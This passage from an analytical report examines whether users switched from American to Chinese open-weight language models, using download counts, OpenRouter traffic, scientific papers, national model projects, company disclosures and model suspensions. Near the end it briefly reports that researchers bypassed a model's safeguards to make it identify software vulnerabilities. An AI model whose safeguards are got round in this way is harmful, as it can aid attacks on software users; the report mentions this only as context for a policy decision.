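The later figure of zero means only that no Llama model was in the monthly top ten, not that people had stopped using Llama. Aubakirova and colleagues also counted traffic from models outside the top ten. Between November 2024 and November 2025, Llama models processed 3.96 trillion tokens, compared with 14.37 trillion for DeepSeek and 5.59 trillion for Qwen. Llama ranked third among open families, ahead of Mistral at 2.92 trillion, though most of its traffic may have come early in that period.

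To measure switching, researchers would need to follow the same users over time, or at least check whether one model's traffic fell when another arrived. Fradkin did the latter for three closed models released in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more traffic than any of the cheap, fast models Fradkin had picked as likely competitors, but none of them, including two versions of Llama, lost traffic as it grew. Fradkin concluded that some releases mainly replace an older model from the same company, while others mainly bring new demand.

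These comparisons are valid only if nothing else affected traffic in the same weeks, and they cover only one service for three months. Nobody has published a similar analysis of DeepSeek R1 or Qwen 3, the releases that matter most here. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that each new leading model simply takes its users from the previous one.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that by the spring of 2026, only 35.8% of apps on OpenRouter used two or more models in a month. For most apps, then, moving to Qwen would mean giving up another model completely. Fradkin looked at four popular apps, two for programming and two for chat, and found that each used a mixture, though these apps may be unusual. One of the chat apps relied mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

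Growth makes it hard to say how many Llama users switched, but newcomers' choices are also useful evidence. In a market that grows sixfold in a year, many users displaced by a restriction would be choosing a model for the first time. Chinese models received about 62% of the added downloads in the year to March 2026, and American models received about a third. These shares show what people chose when American models were available but generally weaker, so the 62% isn't a diversion ratio.

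### Continued use of older Llama models

Some users have hardly moved. In late May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B, nearly two years old, was still the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its instruction-tuned version had 152.4 million downloads, compared with 133.8 million for the equivalent Qwen 2.5 model. Mistral 7B was still in the top five. These are lifetime totals, which favour older models, but Llama's recent downloads are also high. The Llama family gained about 150 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, almost a third of its total by the end of that period, while its token share on OpenRouter was supposedly zero.

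Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) got larger numbers from the dashboard that accompanies *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They reported more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, compared with more than 750 million for small Qwen 2.5 models. Their Llama figure covers only two generations in one year, yet it exceeds Lambert and Brand's total for every Llama model since November 2023. Both sources use Hugging Face data, so the difference must come from how they filter and count. The direction of these series is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one number.

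Automated tests probably account for some of Llama's continuing downloads, but developers also still build on it. Meta's share of new derivatives stayed at around 10% through a year in which it published very little. To switch models, a company with a working product has to test the replacement, rewrite its prompts and perhaps repeat its fine-tuning, and it may not think a somewhat better model is worth the trouble. If the US restricted open-weight releases, such users would probably stay with Llama for a while.

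### Other counts, and the second half of 2026

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. To correct for some of the problems with raw downloads, they counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, since many of these are made by automated software. Their data cover every kind of model on the site, including those that generate images or recognise speech.

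Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. This small lead depends partly on the dates, because the period includes Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 but excludes Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024.

DeepSeek also ranked above Qwen on this measure, with 9.6% of downloads to Qwen's 4.6%, the reverse of Lambert and Brand's ranking. A likely reason is that this measure counts only one download per user per day, which removes many repeated automatic downloads. Those are most common for small models like Qwen's.

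More than half of the downloads in the same comparison were of models from unaffiliated individuals or online communities with no clear home country. Some of these communities mainly repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, about the same share as all American developers combined. A repackaged Qwen or Llama doesn't count towards China or the United States unless the analyst credits it to the original developer. Hugging Face (2026) covers a longer period and also attributes about half of downloads to models by individuals and dispersed groups.

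Longpre and colleagues also found that the American decline began before the Chinese rise. The combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI was between 40% and 60% before late 2022, then fell as people began using the image generator Stable Diffusion and made thousands of adaptations of it. At first, independent developers gained most of the share that American companies lost.

China's lead can look much larger depending on how downloads are counted. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, using figures from the same research project, reported that China had 44.2% of downloads of popular new models and the United States had 27.9%. Longpre and colleagues warn that their public dashboard uses less precise data than their paper and gives slightly different results. The gap between the two sets of figures is large enough that it probably also reflects who gets credit for derivatives and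 repackaged copies. Both sets put China first in 2025, but its lead is much wider in The Decoder's figures.

By mid-2026, Qwen was far ahead of Meta and Google in downloads, by either Alibaba's count or Hugging Face's. On 15 August, Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* checked this against a Hugging Face report published the day before, which gave Qwen 2,045 million downloads so far that year. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face had counted. Even the lower download figure is nine times Meta's 227 million for 2026 and almost five times Google's 418 million, which Rai (2026) took from the same report in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

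Qwen's lead in derivatives is smaller when all derivatives to date are counted. According to the report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama but only 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506, which brings the combined total for Google and Meta to about 141,000, not far short of Qwen's. But developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives every day through the first seven months of 2026, and the report found that this growth did not depend only on new launches. Qwen had become a default choice for many developers, as Llama was in 2024.

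Chinese models processed more tokens on OpenRouter than American ones every week from early May to late November 2026, even counting closed models. In the second week of September, they handled 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens and American models 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. About a third of the traffic is unassigned, so the national figures probably cover only the most popular models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* put the Chinese total at 111 trillion of 210 trillion for the week ending 22 November, with two DeepSeek models in first and second place. These figures probably exaggerate China's position in the wider market, because customers who buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in OpenRouter's data.

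OpenRouter's traffic that week was about 120 times what Fradkin had recorded in April 2025. Nearly all of it had therefore been added since the months when Llama lost its lead, so former Llama users could have generated only a small part of it unless their own use had grown enormously.

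## Which users switched and which did not

Users' public statements about which models they use are better evidence of switching than download and token totals. Scientists name the models in their papers, and governments often do so when they announce a national language model. Companies mostly don't disclose this information, but in 2026 two US House committees got three companies to describe their use of Chinese models.

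### Scientists

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21.3 million scientific articles for the names of language models and found possible matches in 339,787 of them. A match doesn't prove that anyone used the model, and some names have other meanings. "Solar" is a language model, but in most papers the word refers to the sun's energy. For ambiguous names, Dunivin trained a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) to determine from the surrounding passage whether the name referred to the model.

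A second classifier separated passages that reported using a model from those that only mentioned it. "We evaluated this model on three benchmarks" counts as use, but "prior work evaluated this model" does not. Dunivin blanked out the model's name in each passage so the classifier could not learn to associate popular models with use. Its errors should therefore fall fairly evenly across model families. Dunivin trained it on 1,500 passages labelled by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, after checking that model's labels against 150 hand-coded passages. On passages held back from training, the classifier matched DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time.

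A third classifier removed authors' disclosures that they had used ChatGPT or a similar tool to polish their writing. This left Dunivin with 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used a language model in the research itself.

About 60% of those papers used models from two or more families, often because the authors wanted to compare them. Including Qwen in a comparison says little about preference. The other 63,172 papers used one family only, and Dunivin treats these as the better evidence of what researchers choose when they need a single tool. The shares for the first half of 2026 were:

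| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Llama's share of the single-family papers fell 3.4 percentage points in the year after its 2025 peak of 12.0%, far too little to account for Qwen's 22.0%. GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%, so Qwen mostly displaced a closed American family. Dunivin did not follow individual researchers over time, and some of the change must come from people who had never used a language model before.

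The study also shows where the users of Chinese models work, which Hugging Face's public figures do not. Dunivin looked up the institutions of each paper's first and last authors and found a country for 48,129 of the single-family papers. At least one of the two authors worked at a Chinese institution in 28.9% of these. In another 11.5%, neither did, but at least one had a Chinese name. Dunivin observed no link to China in the remaining 59.6%.

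In this group of papers, the share using any open-weight model rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in the first half of 2026. Authors at Chinese institutions account for 44.0% of the rise, although they wrote 24.8% of the papers in 2026. After adjusting for publication date and research area, Dunivin found that they had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model.

Their preference was for Chinese models in particular. Dunivin estimated how likely each group was to choose each kind of model in 2026, again adjusting for research area:

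| Authors | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

If researchers in China simply valued openness more, they should also use more Llama and Mistral than researchers elsewhere, and they use slightly less.

These results count against the claim that Western users in general have moved to Chinese models. In 2026, researchers with no observed link to China were twice as likely to use a non-Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese one, and nearly three quarters of them used a closed model. A large part of Qwen's growth in science comes from Chinese researchers choosing a Chinese model, and a US restriction would have little effect on them.

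Still, among papers with no observed link to China, the share using a Chinese open-weight model has grown about thirtyfold from 0.3% in 2023. Of the papers in this group that used any open-weight model in 2026, about a third used a Chinese one. The group is only a rough stand-in for the West, because it includes authors in Nairobi and Seoul and leaves out researchers with Chinese names at American universities. Papers by authors with Chinese names outside China used Chinese open-weight models 15.4% of the time.

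The main weakness is missing data. Dunivin identified a country for 77.1% of single-family papers overall, but for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The 9.2% is about right if the other Qwen papers came mostly from China, and too low if they came from everywhere. There is some evidence for the first possibility, because country data in 2026 were missing more often for authors with Chinese names. There is also some for the second, because among papers by other authors, Dunivin had a country for 81.4% of those using closed models and only 67.2% of those using open weights. Correcting for that difference alone would raise the 9.2% to about 10.5%. The true figure could be higher, because countries were identified less often for Qwen papers than for other open-weight papers, but only a much larger error would bring it near 37.1%.

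Papers also appear months after the research is done, so these results probably describe choices many researchers made in 2025. Dunivin expects gpt-oss and newer versions of Kimi to become more common as later work comes out.

### National model projects

Governments that commission a national language model usually want to adapt it to local languages and then publish it. Closed services are poorly suited to this, so these governments are among the users most exposed to a US restriction.

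Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* analyses an index that its author helped compile for CNAS, a Washington think tank. As of January 2026, the index listed 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, and 43 of them had released their weights in some form or planned to. Of the 40 projects that disclosed how they built their models, 17 trained one from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, and four did both.

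The 23 projects that adapted existing models reported using 36 base models in total, since several used more than one. Llama accounts for 14, including the bases of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT. Mistral's models account for seven, Gemma for six, Qwen for five, and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper for three. American companies supplied nearly two thirds of the base models, although Qwen was already well ahead of Llama in new derivatives on Hugging Face at the time.

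Those counts include choices that governments made in 2023 and 2024, when Llama and Mistral were stronger relative to Qwen, but in 2025 one new project chose Qwen each quarter. Two were in Thailand, one was in Uganda, and one was in the United Arab Emirates, where K2-Think is a reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5. The fifth Qwen project is Singapore's SEA-LION, which the index dates to its launch in late 2023. SEA-LION's main move to Qwen came two years later, so Qwen's use in national projects is even more recent than the index shows.

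Consensus Drift estimates that if Qwen keeps gaining one project every three months, Chinese models could account for about a quarter of new national builds by the end of 2027. The projection extrapolates from only four projects, and it would change noticeably if one large government changed its mind.

Mistral's experience shows that users can also respond to a favoured supplier falling behind by training their own models. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland all built on Mistral's models, but the index records no new Mistral-based project after Poland's PLLuM in February 2025. European governments' newer projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's ALIA, increasingly trained models from scratch rather than switching to Qwen. Few other users could afford to do that.

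AI Singapore is the best-documented case of a user replacing an American open-weight model with a Chinese one. Its SEA-LION project, a national programme's effort to make models for Southeast Asian languages such as Thai, Malay and Tamil, moved from Meta's models to Qwen, TechNode (2025) reported in November. Its developers built the new version, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, by further training Qwen3-32B on 100 billion tokens of text in the region's languages.

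AI Singapore's move to Qwen was only partial. Version 3 came in two forms, one based on Llama and the other on Google's Gemma, according to the project's paper, *SEA-LION*. In version 4, Qwen replaced Llama, but AI Singapore also built a model on Gemma 3, keeping an American option. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes that model as the best available for Tamil and Filipino. AI Singapore has since built a version 4.5 model on the newer Qwen3.6-27B, according to its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*.

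None of the organisations involved has explained in detail why Llama was replaced. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told TechNode Global that the collaboration would help give the region AI that is "open, affordable, and locally relevant". Language coverage was probably one reason, since Qwen3 was trained on 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba also provided technical support for the training.

Size may have mattered just as much. Alibaba Cloud says the Qwen version runs on a consumer laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, and Google says the same of the Gemma version. Llama 4 was far too large for such a machine, so anyone who wanted a recent model that would run on a laptop had to choose one from another developer, such as Google or Alibaba.

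### American companies

The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) spent seven months investigating the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees questioned companies they already knew or suspected were using Chinese models, so the cases can show how and why companies adopt these models but not how many have.

**Airbnb** runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees quoted the company's public explanation that it preferred Qwen to American alternatives because it is "fast and cheap."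 Airbnb also uses other suppliers, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Qwen as one of the company's 13 AI models.

**DoorDash**, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. Its co-founder Andy Fang said in July that a Moonshot model gave "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", Fortune (2026) reported. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. If that is typical, companies can quickly adopt a new model and quickly replace it with a better or cheaper one, including an American one.

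**Cursor** is the most complicated case. In March 2026 the company launched Composer 2, a programming model sold under its own name. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

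Cursor had a strong commercial motive for making its own model because it resells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also compete with it by selling programming tools at low flat rates. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* reported that Cursor's Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens, compared with $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2.50 for GPT-5.4. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5. It scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly below GPT-5.4, though a company's test of its own product deserves some caution.

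Cursor may not stay with Moonshot. By the time it released Composer 2.5, it was training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early result of their work together. Cursor seems to have used a Chinese base model to compete before it had enough computing power to train its own.

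Fortune, citing the Financial Times, also reported that the startup Lindy had entirely replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek's V4 models. It said Siemens was still experimenting with Chinese models.

| Organisation | Used before | Chinese model adopted | Reasons given or likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Singapore (SEA-LION) | Llama and Gemma | Qwen, alongside Gemma in version 4 | Languages, affordability, size |
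| Cursor | Composer 1.5, with Claude and GPT also on offer | Kimi K2.5, as the base of Composer 2 | Price, less dependence on competitors |
| Lindy | Anthropic's closed models | DeepSeek V4 | Probably price |
| Airbnb | Unclear | Qwen, among 13 models | Speed and price |
| DoorDash | Unclear | Kimi and many others | Quality and price |

Only SEA-LION clearly gave up an American open-weight model for a Chinese one. At Lindy, and to some extent at Cursor, Chinese models replaced closed American models, much as Qwen gained share from GPT in scientific papers. These decisions are therefore only indirect evidence of what people would do if they lost access to new American open weights. Still, some customers of closed American services switched to Chinese models, which weakens the objection that displaced users would simply turn to Claude or GPT.

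The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) lists the companies' reasons for using Chinese models: capability, lower cost, greater customisation and an alternative to depending on a few closed suppliers. These reasons have little to do with China itself, and an American open-weight model of the same quality and price could satisfy all four. The committees concluded in November that no American developer offered one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they cited a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. If they were right, a US restriction in late 2026 would have taken little away from these companies at first.

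Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues argue in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that people took up DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because these were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better. They also report that Alibaba had limited two sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research and that DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. Qwen3 and R1 came with standard licences that let companies use, change and redistribute the models freely. For a company building a product to sell, more permissive terms can matter more than a small difference in benchmark scores.

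The evidence about startups in general is weaker than the evidence for these cases. In The Wire China (2025), Lambert called the public examples "just the tip of the iceberg" and reported hearing of many highly valued American AI startups that were beginning to train models on Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek. Aman Sharma, whose Florida company Lamatic helps businesses build AI products, said that the average startup cares about speed, quality and cost, and that Chinese models balance these well. Both are in a position to know, and their remarks fit what Airbnb and DoorDash say. But neither gave a number or share of startups, and startups that train their own models or hire a firm like Lamatic are probably more willing than most to try a new one. Their remarks don't show that most American startups, or even most of those using open weights, have chosen Chinese models.

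## What happened when American models were withheld or released

American developers have withheld models from users who wanted them several times, though never because of a rule against open weights. Meta refused to license some Llama models in the European Union, then kept its best new model closed for half a year. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two closed models on government orders. Traffic data from the time of the withholding are available only for the suspension. There is more evidence on strong new American releases, because Hugging Face counts downloads from the day a model appears.

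### Llama's exclusion of the European Union

In July 2024, Meta said it would soon release a multimodal Llama, which can process images as well as text, but would not offer it in the EU. RightsTech's *Meta won't release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The main concern was privacy law. According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, EU regulators had said Meta might be breaking the law by training models on data from its social networks, and the company wanted to avoid charges, fines or a ban. Europeans could still use Llama 3.1, which processes only text.

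Llama 3.2 followed in September. Its terms withheld rights to the multimodal models from anyone domiciled in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that the Hugging Face pages also carried a notice that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU." Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4 (the text is in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences). Both models in that release, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so this time the clause covered the whole release.

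The clause had generous exceptions. People in the EU could use products that contained the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* adds that a company based outside the EU could sell such products there and have developers in its EU offices build them. The clause mainly affected European companies and independent developers who wanted to work with the weights directly, roughly the group that a US restriction would displace.

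No published data show what these people used instead. They could have chosen a Qwen vision model, Google's Gemma 3 or a Mistral model. Lambert and Brand report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 64.6 million downloads worldwide by 23 May 2026, compared with 17.9 million for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model. But those totals don't show where the users were, and Qwen's model may have been downloaded more because it was better or easier to run.

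Hugging Face could probably answer the question from its download records. Britain, Norway and Switzerland were outside the exclusion, so a researcher could compare their downloads of vision models with the EU's, before and after September 2024. If Qwen's share rose more in the EU, that would be fairly direct evidence that users replaced Llama with Qwen. The comparison would still cover only vision models, at a time when text-only Llama models remained available.

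### Meta's closed models and its return to open weights

Meta released few open language models in the year after Llama 4. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, a closed model and the first from its new Superintelligence Labs. *Life After Llama* describes this as a move away from the open-weight strategy. However, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised new open models in the same family.

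Meta gave a safety reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", Consensus Drift reported. Meta's internal review had found that the model's chemical and biological capabilities crossed its "high risk" threshold before the company added protections.

| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
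|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published them, but gave no licence to EU-based developers |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld them |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Published them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Published them under its own licence, with limits on commercial use |

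Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported in August that Meta had promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the "next few weeks". Meta took longer than that, releasing them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model, and Meta gave it extra safety training before release.

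This gap is a useful comparison because Meta had been the largest American supplier of open weights. But Llama was already in decline before Meta withheld the weights of its newest model, so the later figures can't separate the effect of that decision from the effect of a weak Llama 4. No usage data isolate the weeks after Muse Spark's launch, either. Consensus Drift predicted that many national projects built on Llama would need another supplier, but its index ends in January 2026, three months too early to test that.

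Other American companies could still release open models in Meta's absence, and OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025 (Lambert and Brand give the month as September). By March 2026, OpenAI's open models had 79.0 million downloads and were being downloaded more each month than Mistral's entire catalogue. DeepSeek's models had 118.0 million downloads over roughly the same period. A US restriction would have blocked gpt-oss too, so anyone who had replaced Llama with it would have needed another model. The effect of Meta's absence therefore probably underestimates how many users a restriction would send to Chinese models.

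### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff, and both models went offline for everyone.

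The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that all other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online throughout.

No public data show what Mythos 5's few users did. For Fable 5, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an individual's study of OpenRouter traffic, gives each developer's share of the tokens in users' prompts. In this table, some developers are combined:

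| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Everyone else | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The five Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly, from 67.6% in the week Fable 5 was suspended to 65.8% in the last week of June, so these figures don't show a net movement from American to Chinese models. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. The timing fits that conclusion, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight programming model, on 16 June, four days after Fable 5 went offline. But GLM's gain was smaller than the other four Chinese developers' combined loss.

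The zeros for Z.ai are also wrong. The same study's daily figures show Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the traffic. GLM's share therefore grew by about five percentage points instead of 6.7.

Z.ai's release of a new model is a more likely trigger for the rise in GLM traffic than the loss of Fable 5, though the loss may have made some programmers keener to try the new model. If people had turned to GLM because they lost Fable 5, its traffic should have risen that weekend. Instead, GLM-5.1 traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and was only 50 billion on Monday. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new model, and reached 600 billion the next day.

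Anthropic's traffic fell only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week of June to 5.63 trillion in the fourth. Many Fable 5 users probably went back to an older Claude model, which they could do without opening a new account.

Over a longer period, Chinese models were clearly gaining American business customers, but the trend began well before the suspension. US companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, peaking at 46%, according to Quartz (2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the share at about 60% in July, after Fable 5 had returned. The two figures may not cover exactly the same companies. Price is at least as good an explanation as the suspension, since an OpenRouter analyst told Quartz that open Chinese models cost 60% to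 90% less than the leading American ones.

OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than most. Fortune (2026) reported spending data from Ramp, a business payments company. Among Ramp customers that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that host open models, including Chinese ones, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, a period that includes the suspension. Most of these companies still weren't paying for such a platform.

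Some experts nevertheless thought that the suspension and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2, Chen and Soni reported in a Reuters article. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* says the delay followed the government's first request to an American developer to limit a launch in advance. Because two American models were restricted and a strong, cheap Chinese one was released in the same month, usage data alone can't separate the effects of the restrictions from those of the release.

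### What the suspension suggests about open weights

Fable 5's users had chosen a closed service, and when it was suspended they could switch to another, Opus 4.8. For people who need open weights, the comparable fallback would be an older American open model such as gpt-oss. The suspension lasted 18 days, which is too short to show when those people would stop using the older model.

Companies are also slow to switch AI providers. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, told Reuters that migrating a business's AI systems usually takes several months, so he and others wouldn't have expected many large companies to leave Anthropic in June, whatever those companies thought of the order. Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, expected developers to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 while continuing to use OpenAI and Anthropic. That also seems the most plausible explanation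 for the traffic.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have built anything on it. In this respect the case is closer to a restriction than it looks, because businesses lost access to an improvement, as they would if an American developer were forbidden to publish its next open model.

Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that developers increasingly see relying only on closed American services as a significant risk. With the suspension, the government had just shown that it could take one away overnight. Restricting open-weight releases wouldn't create quite the same worry, because the government couldn't take away Llama weights already on a company's servers. Customers might still worry that no American successor would follow.

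The episode gives some support to the argument that restricting one country's models is futile. The government issued the order after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic repeated the test, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, so the order did little to restrict that particular capability. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and the vulnerabilities were minor and did not need Fable 5's full ability.

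### Strong American releases and the Relative Adoption Metric

If use follows quality, good new American models should win some users back. Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric to compare a new model's adoption with that of others of similar size, because raw download totals are skewed towards small models.

For a model *m* in size class *b*, *t* days after its release, the metric is

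*RAM*(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) ÷ *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*).

*D* is the model's total downloads by that day. *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest total that models in the same size class had reached at the same age. A score of 1 means the model has matched the tenth-best performer, and a score of 5 means it has five times as many downloads. Lambert and Brand use seven size classes and check each model at up to seven ages, from one week to one year. They chose tenth place over the average because one extremely popular model can greatly raise an average.

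OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B scored 20.3 after 180 days, with 21.5 million downloads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11.0 after 60 days. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 for its first 90 days. Lambert and Brand take such results as a sign of the relative popularity of American models. At 60 days, the last age that all of these models had reached, the comparison looks like this:

| Model | Country | Size class (parameters) | Downloads | Tenth place in class | Score |
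|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | US | 100–250 billion | 6.5 million | 0.48 million | 13.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 100–250 billion | 5.2 million | 0.48 million | 11.0 |
| GLM-5 | China | Over 250 billion | 6.6 million | 0.73 million | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | China | 10–50 billion | 12.7 million | 1.45 million | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | Over 250 billion | 5.6 million | 0.73 million | 7.7 |
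| Qwen3.5 122B | China | 100–250 billion | 3.2 million | 0.48 million | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | China | 1–5 billion | 6.3 million | 1.54 million | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | Over 250 billion | 0.34 million | 0.73 million | 0.5 |

Much of the American models' advantage comes from the tenth-place figures, which can be calculated by dividing a model's downloads by its score. Few developers make models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, so the tenth-place model has few downloads and is easy to beat. In May 2026, four of the ten most downloaded models in that class were Mistral models from 2024. With the same 5.2 million downloads, Nemotron 3 Super would have scored only about 3.4 among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 35B had almost twice as many downloads as gpt-oss 120B after 60 days but scored lower.

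gpt-oss 120B was still a real success. It had 37.8 million downloads by 23 May, more than six times as many as any other model in its class. The smaller gpt-oss 20B led a much more crowded class with 68.3 million, compared with 37.6 million for Qwen 2.5 14B. OpenAI had published almost no open models for years, but within nine months it had the most downloaded model in two of the seven classes.

DeepSeek V3.2's low score, by contrast, understates its use. It had 648,000 downloads after 90 days but 16 million by 23 May, when it was less than 180 days old. That put it fourth among the largest models. Download counts also leave out most of the use that such a large model gets through hosting companies. DeepSeek's models handled 31.1% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, when V3.2's score was below 1.

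### Why Chinese models kept gaining

The American successes came mostly at model sizes that account for a small share of all downloads. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of downloads, and Qwen is strongest there. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

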